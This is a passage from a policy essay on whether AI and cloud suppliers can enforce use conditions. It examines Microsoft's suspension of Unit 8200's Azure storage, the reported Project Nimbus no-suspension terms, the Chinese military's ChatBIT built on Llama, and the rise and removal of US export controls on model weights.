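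This is a weakness in premise 4 that the nuclear cases showed less clearly. A supplier with staff inside a project learns only what those staff are willing and allowed to report. A salesperson may not want to lose a large customer, and an engineer who holds the customer's security clearance may be legally barred from telling head office what the customer is doing. Microsoft seems to have recognised the second problem, since it promises in its final report to review how it handles security clearances in some countries. It has also opened a channel for employees to report suspected misuse anonymously.

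In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an investigation by the company's global management. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the investigators looked at other military units as well as Unit 8200, and that Microsoft alleged its Israeli managers had not been open with headquarters. These claims come partly from unnamed sources. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* reports that Microsoft declined to comment on the investigation.

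Even with full access to the content, a supplier might not be able to tell whether a customer is breaking the terms. Microsoft still sells the ministry AI services that include translation. A request to translate a phone call looks much the same whether the caller is a suspect wiretapped under a court order or one of a million people whose calls the military recorded that hour. To tell the difference, the supplier would have to look at the number of calls and how the customer had collected them.

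### Where the data went

Microsoft could switch off the hosted service quickly, but it took 50 days after The Guardian's article to decide to do so. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions.

Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week requires an average of about 106 gigabits a second, so the transfer was probably visible in Microsoft's network records. Microsoft could perhaps have frozen the data while it investigated, but it would have been holding a government's intelligence files because of a newspaper report, and every other government that uses Azure would have noticed.

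The data's final destination remains unclear. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, from a group of rights organisations, repeats an allegation that Microsoft helped move the data to Israel. Lawfare reports that unnamed Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the cutoff, backed up its data and suffered no operational damage. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but their account fits the early transfer.

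The suspension gave Microsoft very little leverage because the unit had apparently chosen a substitute before Microsoft acted. Microsoft can restore the disabled accounts at any time, but that would not necessarily bring the customer back. JNS reports that by May 2026 the Israeli defence establishment had moved some of its other cloud systems to Amazon and Google and expected to renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale.

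Microsoft also gave up little information by suspending the service, because its investigators worked from records that it already held and kept after the suspension. A supplier that suspends a hosted service can no longer observe future use but keeps its evidence of past use, whereas inspectors who leave a reactor may never be able to reconstruct what happened while they were away.

Microsoft also kept most of the relationship in place. It still protected Israel's networks from cyberattacks and sold the ministry software, cloud services and AI. The rights organisations complained that Microsoft had not said which services it had disabled and which were still running, and its final report does not list them either. Without a list, outsiders cannot judge whether Microsoft separated the harmful services from the harmless ones or only stopped the one newspapers had written about.

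The case for suspending the services that Microsoft disabled was strong. Premise 2 was directly true, because Microsoft's own computers were reportedly holding the forbidden recordings. The case for continuing depended on Microsoft learning something useful from the ongoing storage, but Microsoft had promised not to look at what was stored. The suspension may not have spared any Palestinians from surveillance, because the recordings survived elsewhere. People who think a supplier should not knowingly take part in a wrong will still consider it justified.

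### The reported terms of Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. According to *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a +972 investigation republished by The Wire, leaked documents state that the contract bars the two companies from imposing sanctions like Microsoft's, even if their own policies change. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Guardian's version of the investigation, says the companies cannot suspend or revoke Israel's access even if Israel violates their terms of use.

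Israeli officials reportedly wanted this protection because they feared that employees, shareholders or European courts would push the companies to cut Israel off. That concern is reasonable for a government that runs public services on foreign computers. India had a similar complaint about American fuel in 1978. A clause that protected the customer only against new conditions would have addressed that complaint.

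The reported Nimbus terms go much further, because they also cover violations of existing conditions. A company bound by them could discover forbidden use and still have to keep supplying the customer, so even extensive access would be of little use. The companies might still have other remedies, such as a claim for damages, and their contract could not stop the US government from ordering them to end a service.

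The contract is also a reason to doubt Premise 3, which assumes that other customers will see Microsoft punish a customer and keep their own promises. After seeing that Microsoft can cut them off, they may instead demand Nimbus-style terms from its competitors, which would follow from Gheorghe's argument about competing nuclear suppliers. If the reports about the data and the contract are both right, Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings from a supplier that could suspend service to one that had promised not to.

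### Customers who return under another name

Microsoft knew who its customer was, but a company that sells access to a hosted model online may know only a customer's name, payment card and internet address. A banned customer can return with new details or buy access from a reseller.

Suppose a supplier finds and closes half of a banned customer's hidden accounts each month. A customer who wants to keep 20 accounts open then has to replace ten a month. If each costs $30 to set up, the ban costs the customer $300 a month, which is too little to deter a company that is using the model for something valuable. If the supplier requires proof of who owns each customer, and each new account therefore needs a convincing front company that costs $20,000, the ban costs $200,000 a month.

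The supplier may prefer to leave a suspicious account open for a while to learn which other accounts belong to the same customer. The argument for continuing is strongest here, because the supplier can limit what the account does and close it at any time. But unless the delay has a purpose and a deadline, the supplier is just selling to a customer it has banned.

### Llama and the Chinese military

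Meta released the weights of its Llama models under a licence that forbade military use. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, including two from the military's Academy of Military Sciences, described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built by adapting a Llama model. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought the paper to wider attention that autumn. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* describes this use as a violation of the licence's explicit terms.

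The Llama model had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Meta could not recall or disable the file, and even a successful lawsuit would not have removed the existing copies.

Meta had no way to discover ChatBIT for itself. The project became public because its developers published a paper, and researchers who wanted to hide such work would not publish. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to the total.

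Fortune (2024) describes ChatBIT as a tool for processing intelligence and helping with operational decisions, built on a year-old version of Llama. The ChatBIT paper is weak evidence of harm, because describing a military tool does not show that soldiers used it or that it worked better than a chatbot built on a Chinese model would have. Premise 1 is easy to establish here, but premise 2 remains doubtful.

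Days after the Reuters report, Meta was allowing American military contractors to use Llama. It kept releasing weights openly, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, argued that if the United States did not set the worldwide standard for open models, China would. A supplier whose model becomes the standard may influence how others build their systems, but it gets no information about any particular user and cannot punish one.

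The licence was no easier to enforce afterwards. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a July 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, criticised international bodies on AI for paying too little attention to military uses of open models. A condition on released weights can still guide users who want to obey the law, such as a company that worries about being sued, but it is little more than a request to a foreign army.

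### The American control on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration created an export control for some model weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that exporters would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models anywhere in the world, and that the Commerce Department would review every application with a presumption of denial. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about as many as 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example could perform in a month.

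The control would not have applied to Llama because, as the law firm King & Spalding notes, it excluded open-weight models, along with closed models below the threshold. It also covered weights that foreign companies produced using advanced chips made with American technology, but an exception let some trusted recipients receive weights without a licence. The government was thus regulating weights that companies already had commercial reasons to guard.

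There was still a case for requiring a licence. An American company may want to put a closed model's weights in a foreign data centre, for a government customer or to serve users in the region. Once the weights are there, someone could steal or copy them, and no later cutoff would get them back. A licence application would have let the government ask about security before the weights left the country.

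The control probably never blocked a shipment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing it. The department formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. According to Holland & Knight, the department also removed the part covering weights produced abroad.

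The law on hosted access, by contrast, has tightened. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the department's earlier advice that providing computing power as a service fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November rule makes a large exception to that advice.

The United States has therefore tightened its rules on supply that a company can monitor and stop, and dropped its specific control on closed model weights, which nobody can take back once they are supplied. Other export rules may still block a sale of closed weights to a company on the Entity List. Otherwise, the developer now mostly decides who may hold a copy, and must do so before it knows whether the customer will keep its promises.
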